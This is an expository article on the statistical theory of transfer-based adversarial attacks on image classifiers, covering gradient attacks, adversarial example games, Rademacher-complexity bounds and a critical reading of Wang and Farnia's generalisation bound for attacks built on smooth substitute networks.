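# Generalisation error of black-box adversarial attacks: the gap between empirical and population transferability

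## Transfer attacks and the samples they depend on

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it a wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that images altered to fool one neural network also fool some others, even those with a different architecture or different training data. This effect is called transfer, and it lets an attacker target a model they cannot inspect by preparing altered images on their own model and submitting them to the other one. Because the attacker works from a finite set of images, the attack's success rate on those images may differ from its expected success rate on new images from the same source. This difference is the attack's generalisation error.

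The model the attacker holds is the substitute model (many papers write "surrogate"), and the unseen model under attack is the target model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the strict form of the setting, in which the attacker can read the substitute's parameters but sends the target no queries. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call this "black box without probing". Even here, the attacker has some knowledge of the target. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume that the attacker can name a set of models containing the target, called the target class. This class can range from a single known model to every network of a given architecture.

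Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained a small network, the substitute, on one half and a second network of the same design, the target, on the other. They then altered the images of a separate test set until the substitute misclassified every one. The target misclassified 5.9% of these altered images. This percentage is the transfer rate, the share of attacked inputs that a given target misclassifies. It is low, considering that the target already misclassified 2.1% of the unaltered test images, and 2.4% when the alteration was random noise of about the same size. But when the experimenters increased the same alterations from an average size of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), the target's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

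### How an attack computes a perturbation

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $h$ for the substitute. A loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

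The norm $\|\cdot\|$ determines how the size of a perturbation is measured. Under the max norm, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ allows every pixel value to change by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the Euclidean norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a deep network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaces the loss with its linear approximation around $x$, which is maximised by changing every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

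$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(h(x),y)\big)$$

This is the max-norm form of the fast gradient method (FGM); the Euclidean form is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\nabla_x\ell/\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$. If the gradient has $d$ coordinates of average magnitude $m$, the max-norm step raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon m d$. Because an image has many coordinates, this increase can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

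Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(h(x^t),y)\big)\Big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step moves it outside. The usual version starts from a random point within the budget.

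All these gradients are computed on the substitute, and a better solution on the substitute need not be a better attack on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked 1,000 images with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the substitute. The one-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 54.6%. The plain iterated attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Against ViT, a transformer-based image classifier, the one-step attack succeeded on 11.9% and the iterated attack on 7.5%. Iteration itself isn't the cause of the weaker transfer, since an iterated attack that averages its gradients over successive steps reached 57.9% on VGG-16. Every model is tested on the same images, so a drop in success from the substitute to a target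 is not a generalisation error over inputs.

### Sample averages and expectations

Statistical learning theory supplies the vocabulary for that other kind of drop. Suppose a source, the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, produces labelled inputs, and somebody draws $n$ of them independently. The sample average of a model's loss (its empirical risk) is what one can compute, and the expectation (its population risk) is the average over everything the source could produce:

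$$\hat L(h) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(x_i),y_i), \qquad L(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The generalisation error is the difference between the empirical and population values, with the sign chosen so that a positive error means the classifier or attack did better on the sample than it will in general. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses the usual convention for classifiers, $L(h)-\hat L(h)$, which is the population loss minus the empirical loss. An attacker wants a high loss, so the order is reversed for attacks. Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, subtract the population value from the empirical value, where each value is the loss of the most resistant model in the target class.

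If $h$ had been fixed before anyone drew the sample, the two averages would approach each other at the familiar rate of $1/\sqrt n$ and there would be little more to discuss. Training breaks this, because it picks $h$ after looking at the sample, and may pick a model whose sample average is unusually favourable. The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which means that the gap is small for every candidate at once, including whichever one training picks. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of loss functions $g$ that the candidates give rise to, and $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$. The quantity to control is the largest gap in the set:

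$$\mathrm{UD}_n=\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(z_i)-\mathbb{E}[g(z)]\Big|.$$

How large it can get depends on how flexible the set is. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by tossing a fair coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each data point and asking how closely the best member of the set can match the coin tosses:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{G})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big|\Big].$$

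A set that can match pure noise can also match the accidents of a particular sample. The theorem that ties the two together holds for functions with values between $-b$ and $b$. With probability at least $1-\omega$ over the draw of the sample,

$$\mathrm{UD}_n\ \le\ 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{G})+b\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\omega)}{n}}.$$

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that the proof checker Lean verifies line by line. The proof follows the standard textbook argument, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also uses. One step replaces the unknown expectation with the average over a second, imaginary sample. Swapping a point with its counterpart in that sample leaves the joint distribution unchanged, which allows the random signs to be introduced. Another step uses the fact that changing a single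 data point moves $\mathrm{UD}_n$ by at most $2b/n$, so $\mathrm{UD}_n$ is rarely far from its mean.

With $b=1$, $\omega=0.05$ and the 30,000 images in half of MNIST, the square-root term is about 0.014. The rest of the bound depends on $\mathfrak{R}_n$. For a single fixed function, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.006. For a set of functions that can reproduce any pattern of signs, it equals 1 and the bound exceeds 2, which is useless because two numbers between $-1$ and $1$ never differ by more than 2. A useful bound for neural networks therefore needs some restriction on the networks, typically on the size of their weights.

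Adversarial versions apply the same tools to a different set of functions. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) replaces each ordinary loss with the worst loss within the perturbation budget and measures the complexity of the resulting functions. For a transfer attack, the quantity to average is $\ell(f(x+\delta(x,y)),y)$, where $f$ is a target model and $\delta(x,y)$ is the attack scheme, the rule that assigns a perturbation to every labelled input. A uniform bound has to cover variation in both the target and the scheme.

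### Two ways for the sample to enter the attack

FGM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each input. With the substitute's weights frozen, a given image and starting point produce the same perturbation however many other images are attacked. The finite sample affects the attack earlier, when it is used to train the substitute, because its chance features influence the weights and therefore the gradients that the attack follows. One might therefore suspect a link between an attack's generalisation error and the substitute's accuracy gap, which is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. They are still separate quantities, since the accuracy gap involves no perturbation and no target model.

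Other attacks learn from a set of images directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for one perturbation $v$ that fools a network $h$ when added to almost any image. Their algorithm walks through a set $X$ of $m$ images. Whenever the current $v$ fails on an image, it adds the smallest extra push that carries that image across the network's decision boundary, then shrinks the total back into the budget. It stops when the fooling rate on $X$ reaches a chosen level. So the algorithm watches the quantity on the left, while the attacker cares about the one on the right:

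$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i+v)\ne h(x_i)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(h(x+v)\ne h(x)\big).$$

Here the attack itself has a training set and can overfit it in the ordinary sense, although on their six networks the fooling rate on fresh images stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the rate on $X$. (A fooling rate counts changed labels, whereas a transfer rate counts wrong ones. For an accurate model the two lie close together.)

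A generator network is a more flexible version of the same idea. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) train a second network that takes an image and returns a perturbation, which they rescale to fit the budget. Training adjusts the generator's weights over many images until its outputs fool a fixed classifier. The attacker then no longer needs the classifier and can perturb a new image with one pass through the generator. If the input is a fixed random pattern instead of an image, the generator produces a universal perturbation. Data can affect attacks of this type twice, once in fitting the attack and once in training the classifier that guides it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew their 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, which had also been used to train the networks.

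### Three finite samples

A reported transfer rate depends on three finite sets: the inputs used to build the attack, the inputs used to score it, and the models involved.

An attack's generalisation error is the difference between how well it works on the inputs used to build it and how well it works on fresh ones. The MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues gives two other gaps that are easily mistaken for this error. The substitute made no errors on its own half of the training data and 2% on the test set, so its accuracy gap was 2 points. The altered test images fooled the substitute every time and the target 5.9% of the time, a fall of 94 points that comes entirely from the change of model. Estimating the attack's generalisation error would require holding the target fixed, altering the substitute's 30,000 training images and the test images by the same recipe, and comparing the target's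 error on the two sets. Szegedy and colleagues altered only test images here, so the error cannot be calculated from their experiment. Their split of the training data is still the right design for estimating it, because a target trained on the same half as the substitute would fit those images closely, which would distort the comparison. Wang and Farnia divide their training data in the same way for the same reason.

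In the setting of Bose and colleagues, the attacker receives the inputs to corrupt as part of the task. An attacker who only wants to fool a model on those inputs needs the attack to generalise across models, but not across inputs.

A transfer rate measured on a few thousand scoring inputs may differ from the true rate for that attack and that target. If nobody used the images to design the attack, the measured rate is a plain average with no selection in it, and its precision depends mostly on the number of images. In the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues describe, the organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, gave entrants 1,000 of them for development, and kept 5,000 secret for the final ranking. The 1,000 images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, had already been used in many earlier papers. Whenever a researcher tunes an attack on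 such a set, its images become building inputs, even if the paper labels them differently.

Models form a sample too. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) holds one altered input $(x,y)$ fixed and averages over $N$ substitutes with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, then compares the result with the expectation over all the models one might meet:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(f(\theta_i;x),y\big)\qquad\text{against}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f(\theta;x),y)\big].$$

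The mathematics is similar to the earlier kind, but the samples are models instead of images, and the question is how many substitutes an attacker needs before success on them is a guide to success on other models. The MNIST experiment had only three networks: the substitute, a target of identical design trained on the other half of the data, and a third network with different layer widths trained on the same half as the substitute. At the larger perturbation size, the substitute's altered images fooled the third network 98% of the time and the target 43% of the time. In that experiment, shared data mattered more than shared architecture.

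Adding more substitutes helps only to the extent that the target resembles them. Even a large collection of convolutional networks may be poor at predicting whether an attack will work on a transformer. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) therefore bounds an attack's error on the target by two main terms, its error on the substitute and the largest disagreement between any two models in the class that contains both the substitute and the target.

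## Defining the gap between empirical and population transferability

An attacker who cannot query the target must choose an attack before knowing which model it will face. If they know only that the target belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, the most they can guarantee is the attack's performance against the member of $\mathcal{F}$ that resists it best. Wang and Farnia define the attack generalisation error as the difference between this guarantee's value on a sample and its value under the data distribution. The guarantee comes from a two-player game that Bose and colleagues set up in 2020.

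### The adversarial example game

One player, the generator $g$, takes a labelled input and some random noise $z$ and returns an altered input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The other player picks a classifier $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$. The generator wants a high loss and the classifier wants a low one:

$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big].$$

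The generator moves first, and the classifier with the lowest expected loss on its outputs responds. If a generator achieves the value $v$ in this game, every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, including the target, has an expected loss of at least $v$ on its outputs. In practice, Bose and colleagues train the generator against a "representative classifier", a second neural network used in place of the best defender. They then test the generator's outputs on targets not used in training.

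The value of the game depends on the class $\mathcal{F}$. Adding classifiers to $\mathcal{F}$ can lower the minimum but never raise it, because the best defender in a larger class is at least as good. Bose and colleagues computed the best attacks against linear and polynomial classifiers on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, and found that the value was lower for the larger classes. The attack on linear classifiers slid each crescent sideways as a block, while the attack on polynomial classifiers pushed the tips of the crescents together.

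A class can also be too large if it includes classifiers that nobody would deploy because they do well on attacked inputs but badly on ordinary ones. Bose and colleagues therefore add a second term to the game, the classifier's loss on unaltered reference data, and report that the most effective attacks need this term.

### When the order of play matters

Adversarial training, the usual way of making a classifier robust, reverses the order of play. The classifier moves first, and the attacker responds knowing the classifier. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value.

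Proposition 1 of Bose and colleagues gives conditions under which the two values are equal. The loss and the distance must be convex, the generator may be any measurable function that stays within the budget, and the class $\mathcal{F}$ must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its classifiers. The proof replaces the generator with the distribution of attacked inputs it produces. The expected loss is linear in that distribution and convex in $f$. The set of available distributions is also convex, because a generator can use part of its noise $z$ to choose at random between the outputs of two other generators. Fan's 1953 minimax theorem then implies that the two values are equal.

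The class of all measurable functions and the class of linear classifiers on fixed features are both convex. The class of neural networks with a fixed architecture is not, because the average of two such networks is generally a function that the architecture cannot express. Bose and colleagues state that they do not prove the result for neural networks.

They solve the linear case exactly. Take labels $y=\pm1$, classifiers $f_w(x)=w^\top x$, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$ and a max-norm budget. The strongest attack on a given $w$ lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so a defender who moves first solves

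$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\Big].$$

Let $w^*$ be the solution, and suppose that none of its coordinates is zero. Proposition 2 states that the optimal generator is

$$g^*(x,y)=x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

This is clearly the best attack on $w^*$, but we still need to prove that no other linear classifier does better against it. With the generator fixed, the defender's loss is convex in $w$. Near $w^*$, it equals the objective above because $w^\top\mathrm{sign}(w^*)=\|w\|_1$ there. Its gradient at $w^*$ is therefore zero, so by convexity $w^*$ is a global minimum. The attack ignores the noise and shifts all inputs with the same label by the same vector, which moves each class towards the decision boundary.

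This simple case has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, but such an equilibrium need not exist in general. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example without one. Half of the data lie at 0 and have label $-1$. The other half have label $+1$ and lie at $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Of the two classifiers, $f_1$ predicts $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, and $f_2$ only to the right of $1/2$. Without an attack, each misclassifies a quarter of the data.

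The attacker can move every $+1$ point to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong. For the points at 0 there is a choice: a move to $-1$ fools only $f_1$, and a move to $1$ fools only $f_2$. Whichever move the attacker fixes, the defender can switch to the other classifier, and the attacker then wants to change the move. The error rate under best play depends on who commits first and on whether they may flip a coin:

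| Who commits first | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker, with one fixed move per point | 1/2 |
| Attacker, flipping a coin for each point at 0 | 3/4 |
| Defender, flipping a coin between $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 3/4 |
| Defender, with one fixed classifier | 1 |

Meunier and colleagues prove that the two middle rows agree for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. For such a loss, the two orders of play give the same value when both sides may randomise, even if the class of classifiers is not convex.

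A transfer attacker always commits first, so only the top half of the table applies. In that half, the attacker can raise the guarantee from 1/2 to 3/4 by flipping a coin. Randomising does not help the defender once the attack is fixed, because the error of a mixture of classifiers is an average of its members' errors, and the best single member does at least as well. A guarantee against each model in a class therefore also holds against targets that choose among those models at random.

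### The two scores and their difference

Wang and Farnia drop the noise, so that the attack is a fixed scheme $\delta(x,y)$, and score it by the loss of the most resistant target. The empirical transferability score uses the $n$ attacked inputs in the sample, and the population transferability score uses the data distribution:

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{transfer}}(\delta)=\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta(x_i,y_i)),y_i\big),$$

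$$L_{\mathrm{transfer}}(\delta)=\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x+\delta(x,y)),y\big)\big].$$

Their Definition 1 sets the attack generalisation error to

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gen}}(\delta)=\hat L_{\mathrm{transfer}}(\delta)-L_{\mathrm{transfer}}(\delta).$$

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the most resistant target on the attacked sample misclassifies 60% of it, and the most resistant target under the data distribution misclassifies 45%, the generalisation error is $+0.15$, so the attack is weaker than it looked on the sample. A negative error means the attack is stronger than it looked.

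Different models may attain the two minima, since the target that resists best on the sample may simply have been lucky with those inputs. Even so, the error can't be larger in size than the biggest gap between sample average and expectation for any single target:

$$|\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gen}}(\delta)|\ \le\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta(x_i,y_i)),y_i\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x+\delta(x,y)),y\big)\big]\Big|.$$

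If two functions on $\mathcal{F}$ never differ by more than $u$, their minima differ by at most $u$. The right-hand side is the uniform deviation from statistical learning theory, applied to attacked inputs. Wang and Farnia can therefore adapt uniform-convergence tools to bound the error for attacks built on smooth substitute networks.

The definition follows the usual one for other problems with two opposed players, such as training generative adversarial networks. Researchers have not settled on that convention, and *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (2022) examines which definition to use.

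### Two biases in the empirical score

The sign the error tends to have is a separate question from its size. Wang and Farnia do not make the argument here, which applies a standard fact about optimising over a sample to their definition.

Take an attack scheme that somebody fixed before drawing the sample. Write $\hat R(f)$ for the average loss of target $f$ on the attacked sample and $R(f)$ for its expectation. On any sample, the smallest average is no larger than the average of any particular target $f$, so $\min_{f'}\hat R(f')\le\hat R(f)$. Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives $\mathbb{E}[\min_{f'}\hat R(f')]\le R(f)$. This holds for every $f$, including the most resistant one, and therefore

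$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\hat R(f)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}R(f).$$

On average, the empirical score of a fixed attack is too low and its generalisation error is negative or zero. *Non-indexability of the Stochastic Appointment Scheduling Problem* (2017) gives the same short derivation for the cost of an appointment schedule. According to *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), this kind of bias shrinks steadily as the sample grows, but often so slowly that it still matters in large samples.

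Two targets are enough to show the effect. Suppose each target misclassifies an attacked input with probability 0.5, independently of the other target and of the other inputs. The population score is then 0.5. The lower of the two observed error rates averages about 0.36 with $n=4$ attacked inputs and about 0.47 with $n=100$. For larger samples, the shortfall from 0.5 is close to $0.28/\sqrt n$. With ten such targets, the lowest observed error rate averages about 0.42 at $n=100$.

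The bias is large in this example because the targets fail independently. If two targets always fail on the same inputs, their averages are identical and the bias disappears. The bias is also negligible when one target is much more resistant than the others, because that target then has the lowest average on nearly every sample.

A very flexible class has the opposite problem. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains networks that can memorise all $n$ attacked inputs with their correct labels, the empirical score is close to zero for any attack, even if the attack works well on new inputs.

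Fitting the attack to the sample raises the score. Suppose there is one target, and the attacker tries several schemes and keeps the one with the highest average loss on the sample. Reversing the argument above shows that the expected value of this highest average is at least the true expected loss of the best scheme, which is at least that of the scheme the attacker kept. With a single target, the expected error is therefore positive or zero.

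Both effects occur when the attacker fits a scheme against a class. The table extends the example to several schemes. Every scheme fools every target with probability 0.5, so every population score is 0.5. All outcomes are independent, and the attacker keeps the scheme with the best empirical score on four inputs.

| Schemes tried | Targets in the class | Average empirical score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.36 |
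| 2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 |

An attack can overfit and still have a generalisation error near zero, because the bias from fitting the attack to the sample and the bias from taking the minimum over targets may cancel. An experimenter can largely separate the two by freezing the attack and scoring it again on a fresh sample of the same size. Taking the minimum lowers both scores by a similar amount, so most of the difference between them comes from fitting. The effect of fitting is hard to predict for an attack computed on a substitute model, because the sample then influences the attack only through the substitute's weights.

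### A guarantee for a class and a rate for one target

Published experiments usually report transfer rates against particular targets rather than either score. If the loss counts errors and the target belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, the expected transfer rate against it is at least the population transferability score and may be far higher.

Bose and colleagues trained a generator against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories, and tested it on five architectures. The error rates averaged 90.5%, ranging from 80.2% on Wide ResNets to 97.1% on other ResNet-18s. In another experiment, they attacked a public, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which misclassified only 21.6% of the attacked images, compared with 12.9% of the unaltered ones. Any class that includes this model has a score of at most about 0.22 for that attack, however well the attack works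 on the other models.

For an attacker targeting a particular system, the transfer rate against a similar model is the more useful measure. It is also easy to obtain and, unlike the empirical score, is unbiased when the attack and the target are both fixed in advance. But it does not guarantee a similar rate against any other model.

The worst-case score suits claims about a whole class, such as the claim that no network of a given design will withstand an attack. Nobody can compute it exactly for neural networks, because that would require finding the weights that best resist the attack. A network trained on the attacked inputs is only one member of the class, as is each target in a benchmark, so each gives only an upper limit on the score. The score can also be too pessimistic for an attacker, since the most resistant member may be a network fitted to that attack, while most real targets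 were not trained on it.

Wang and Farnia use the worst-case score in their theory and the transfer rate in their experiments. They attack test images and count a target's errors only among images that the target classifies correctly without the attack. The "generalization error" column in their tables contains the substitute's accuracy gap. So they prove a bound on the attack generalisation error but do not measure it.

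### Attacks on every defender of a given size

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss define the target class as all defenders whose computation fits within a fixed size, rather than as a family of networks. They model the attacker and each defender as circuits of logic gates, where the number of gates roughly tracks running time. Both can draw labelled examples from the data distribution. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender answers each one and may flag it as suspicious.

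The attack is transferable if two conditions hold for every defender of size $S_B$. The defender's expected share of wrong answers must be at least some constant $c$, and the rate at which it flags the attacker's inputs must differ by less than $s$ from the rate for natural inputs. Either condition alone is easy to meet. An attacker could meet the first by sending nonsense that no small circuit answers correctly, or the second by forwarding natural inputs.

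This definition replaces the perturbation budget with a requirement that attacked inputs pass for natural ones. Both of its conditions are expectations over the data, the samples the parties draw and their random choices, so it has no empirical score and no attack generalisation error to define. A finite sample limits what the attacker can learn, but the attack counts as transferable only if it works in expectation.

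Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a task with such an attack from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A natural input consists of a public key, an unencrypted bit and an encryption of the same bit. The bit is the correct label, so the task is trivial to learn. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one but leaves the encrypted bit, which still determines the label, unchanged. A defender who cannot break the encryption cannot detect the mismatch or recover the label, and is wrong about half the time.

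Their main result on classification is that, for any task that sufficiently small circuits can learn, there is either an attack of size of order $S$ that beats every defender of size well below $\sqrt S$, or a defence of size of order $S$ that withstands every attacker of size well below $\sqrt S$. The proof again uses a zero-sum game with randomised play. There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so an optimal mixture exists without any convexity assumption. A nearly optimal mixture needs roughly as many circuits as each circuit has gates, which is why the bounds involve $\sqrt S$.

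The constants are modest. At one setting, the result guarantees either an attack that causes an error rate of at least 10% and shifts flag rates by less than 0.01, or a defence that, against each attacker, either keeps the error rate below 25% or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.00005. The result also requires every input to have a single correct label. For generative tasks, where many answers can be valid, the same paper uses cryptographic assumptions to construct a case with neither an attack nor a defence when the size advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

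The definition refines one in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024). That paper proves that tasks of bounded VC dimension have a defence against all attackers, even those with unlimited computation. (The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way.) Linear classifiers in a fixed number of dimensions have bounded VC dimension, yet Proposition 2 gives an optimal attack on them. The two results are compatible because a classifier in the adversarial example game must label every input, whereas the defender in the 2024 paper may reject a suspicious batch.

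## A bound for attacks built on smooth substitute networks

Wang and Farnia prove an upper bound on the generalisation error of attacks computed on a substitute network. Their Theorem 1 requires the substitute to be smooth, meaning that the gradient of its loss changes gradually as the input moves. Smoothness ensures that small changes in the substitute's weights cause only small changes in the attack, so limiting the weights also limits how closely the attack can fit its sample. The printed proof has several gaps, but a bound of the same general form can probably be proved. A bigger limitation is that, unless the substitute's weights are tiny, the theorem covers only perturbations far smaller than those allowed in the paper's experiments.

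### A penalty in place of a budget

The usual attack maximises the loss within a budget $\varepsilon$. On a deep network, several different perturbations may reach that maximum, and a tiny change in the weights can make the best one jump from one side of the input to the other. Wang and Farnia therefore drop the budget and charge the attacker for size. They call an attack $\lambda$-optimal for the substitute $h_w$ if it gives every labelled input the perturbation that maximises

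$$\ell\big(h_w(x+\delta),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the perturbations smaller. They are longer for inputs where the loss is steep, because the increase in loss outweighs the penalty on length. Euclidean FGM, by contrast, gives every input a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$.

A loss is $\kappa$-smooth if moving the input by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\kappa$ times that distance. Such a loss can curve upwards at a rate of at most $\kappa$, while the penalty curves downwards at the rate $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\kappa$, the penalty dominates and the objective is concave with a single peak. The gradient of the objective is zero at the peak, which gives

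$$\nabla_x\ell\big(h_w(x+\delta^*),y\big)=\lambda\,\delta^*.$$

So the best perturbation is the loss gradient divided by $\lambda$, with the gradient taken at the attacked input. If $u=x+\delta^*$ is the attacked input, the equation becomes $x=u-\frac1\lambda\nabla_x\ell(h_w(u),y)$. One gradient step back from $u$ recovers the original, and the attack is the inverse of that step. Proposition 1 of Wang and Farnia writes this as

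$$\delta^*(x,y)=\Big(\mathrm{Id}-\frac1\lambda\nabla_x\,\ell\circ h_w\Big)^{-1}(x,y)-x,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the map that leaves $x$ unchanged.

The proposition allows $\kappa=\lambda$, but in that case a maximum may not exist. For example, if the input is a single number and the loss is $\lambda x^2/2$, the two curvatures cancel and leave a sloping straight line. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by requiring $\kappa\le\lambda(1-\tau)$ for some $\tau>0$. That margin also makes the attack easy to compute. Starting from $\delta=0$, the attacker repeatedly replaces $\delta$ with the gradient at $x+\delta$ divided by $\lambda$, and each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $1-\tau$.

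Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, had already used this attack to train robust classifiers, under the name Wasserstein risk minimisation. They also analysed FGM, but had to assume that the loss gradient never falls below some minimum length. FGM rescales every gradient to length $\varepsilon$, so where the gradient is close to zero, a small change in the weights can reverse the perturbation. The $\lambda$-optimal attack does not rescale the gradient this way, so it does not need the assumption.

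### How large the perturbations can be

The substitute is a network

$$h_w(x)=W_L\,\phi_L\big(W_{L-1}\cdots\phi_1(W_0x)\big),$$

with weight matrices $W_i$ and activation functions $\phi_i$. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and $\gamma_i$ is an upper limit on both the slope and the curvature of $\phi_i$ (take $\gamma_0=1$, since no activation precedes $W_0$). The factor for layer $i$ is $\gamma_i\|W_i\|_2$. Two combinations of these factors do most of the work:

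$$L_w=\prod_{i=0}^{L}\gamma_i\|W_i\|_2,\qquad P_w=\sum_{i=0}^{L}\ \prod_{j=0}^{i}\gamma_j\|W_j\|_2.$$

Moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most $L_w$. $P_w$ stands for a sum that Wang and Farnia write out in full. Their Lemma 1, taken from Farnia and colleagues, gives the smoothness constant of the loss as $\kappa=L_wP_w$.

If the network has three matrices and every layer factor equals 2, then $L_w=8$, $P_w=2+4+8=14$ and $\kappa=112$. Each term of $P_w$ bounds how much the network has stretched the input before a point where curvature can enter. The bound is 2 before the first activation, 4 before the second and 8 before the loss.

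The condition printed in Theorem 1 differs from Lemma 1 in that its inner product runs to $L$ instead of $i$, which gives $8\times(8+8+8)=192$ in this example. This looks like an index slip. It is harmless when every factor is at least 1, because the condition then requires more smoothness than the proof needs. With three factors of $1/2$, however, the printed constant is $3/64$ and the correct one is $7/64$. The printed condition would then allow attacks that the proof does not cover, so Lemma 1's constant is the one to use.

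Lemma 2 limits the size of the perturbation. The loss gradient is never longer than $L_w$, and the perturbation is that gradient divided by $\lambda$, so

$$\|\delta^*_w(x,y)\|_2\ \le\ \frac{L_w}{\lambda}\ \le\ \frac{1-\tau}{P_w}.$$

The second inequality uses the smoothness condition. In the example, no perturbation can be longer than $8/112=1/14$, or about 0.07.

For their Euclidean attacks, Wang and Farnia set the budget to 5% of the mean input norm. They don't report the value, but Farnia and colleagues used the same rule on CIFAR-10 and got about 2.44, which is 34 times $1/14$. Rescaling the pixels does not reduce this ratio. If the attacker divides every input by 10 and multiplies $W_0$ by 10 to compensate, $P_w$ grows tenfold and the limit on the perturbation shrinks tenfold.

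Smaller weights raise the limit, but with all three factors at 1 it is only $1/3$, well short of 2.44. Three factors of 0.29 would be enough, but $L_w$ would then be about 0.024. Moving the input by 2.44 would change the network's output by at most 0.06, which is too little for the substitute to be much of a guide to where a target is weak.

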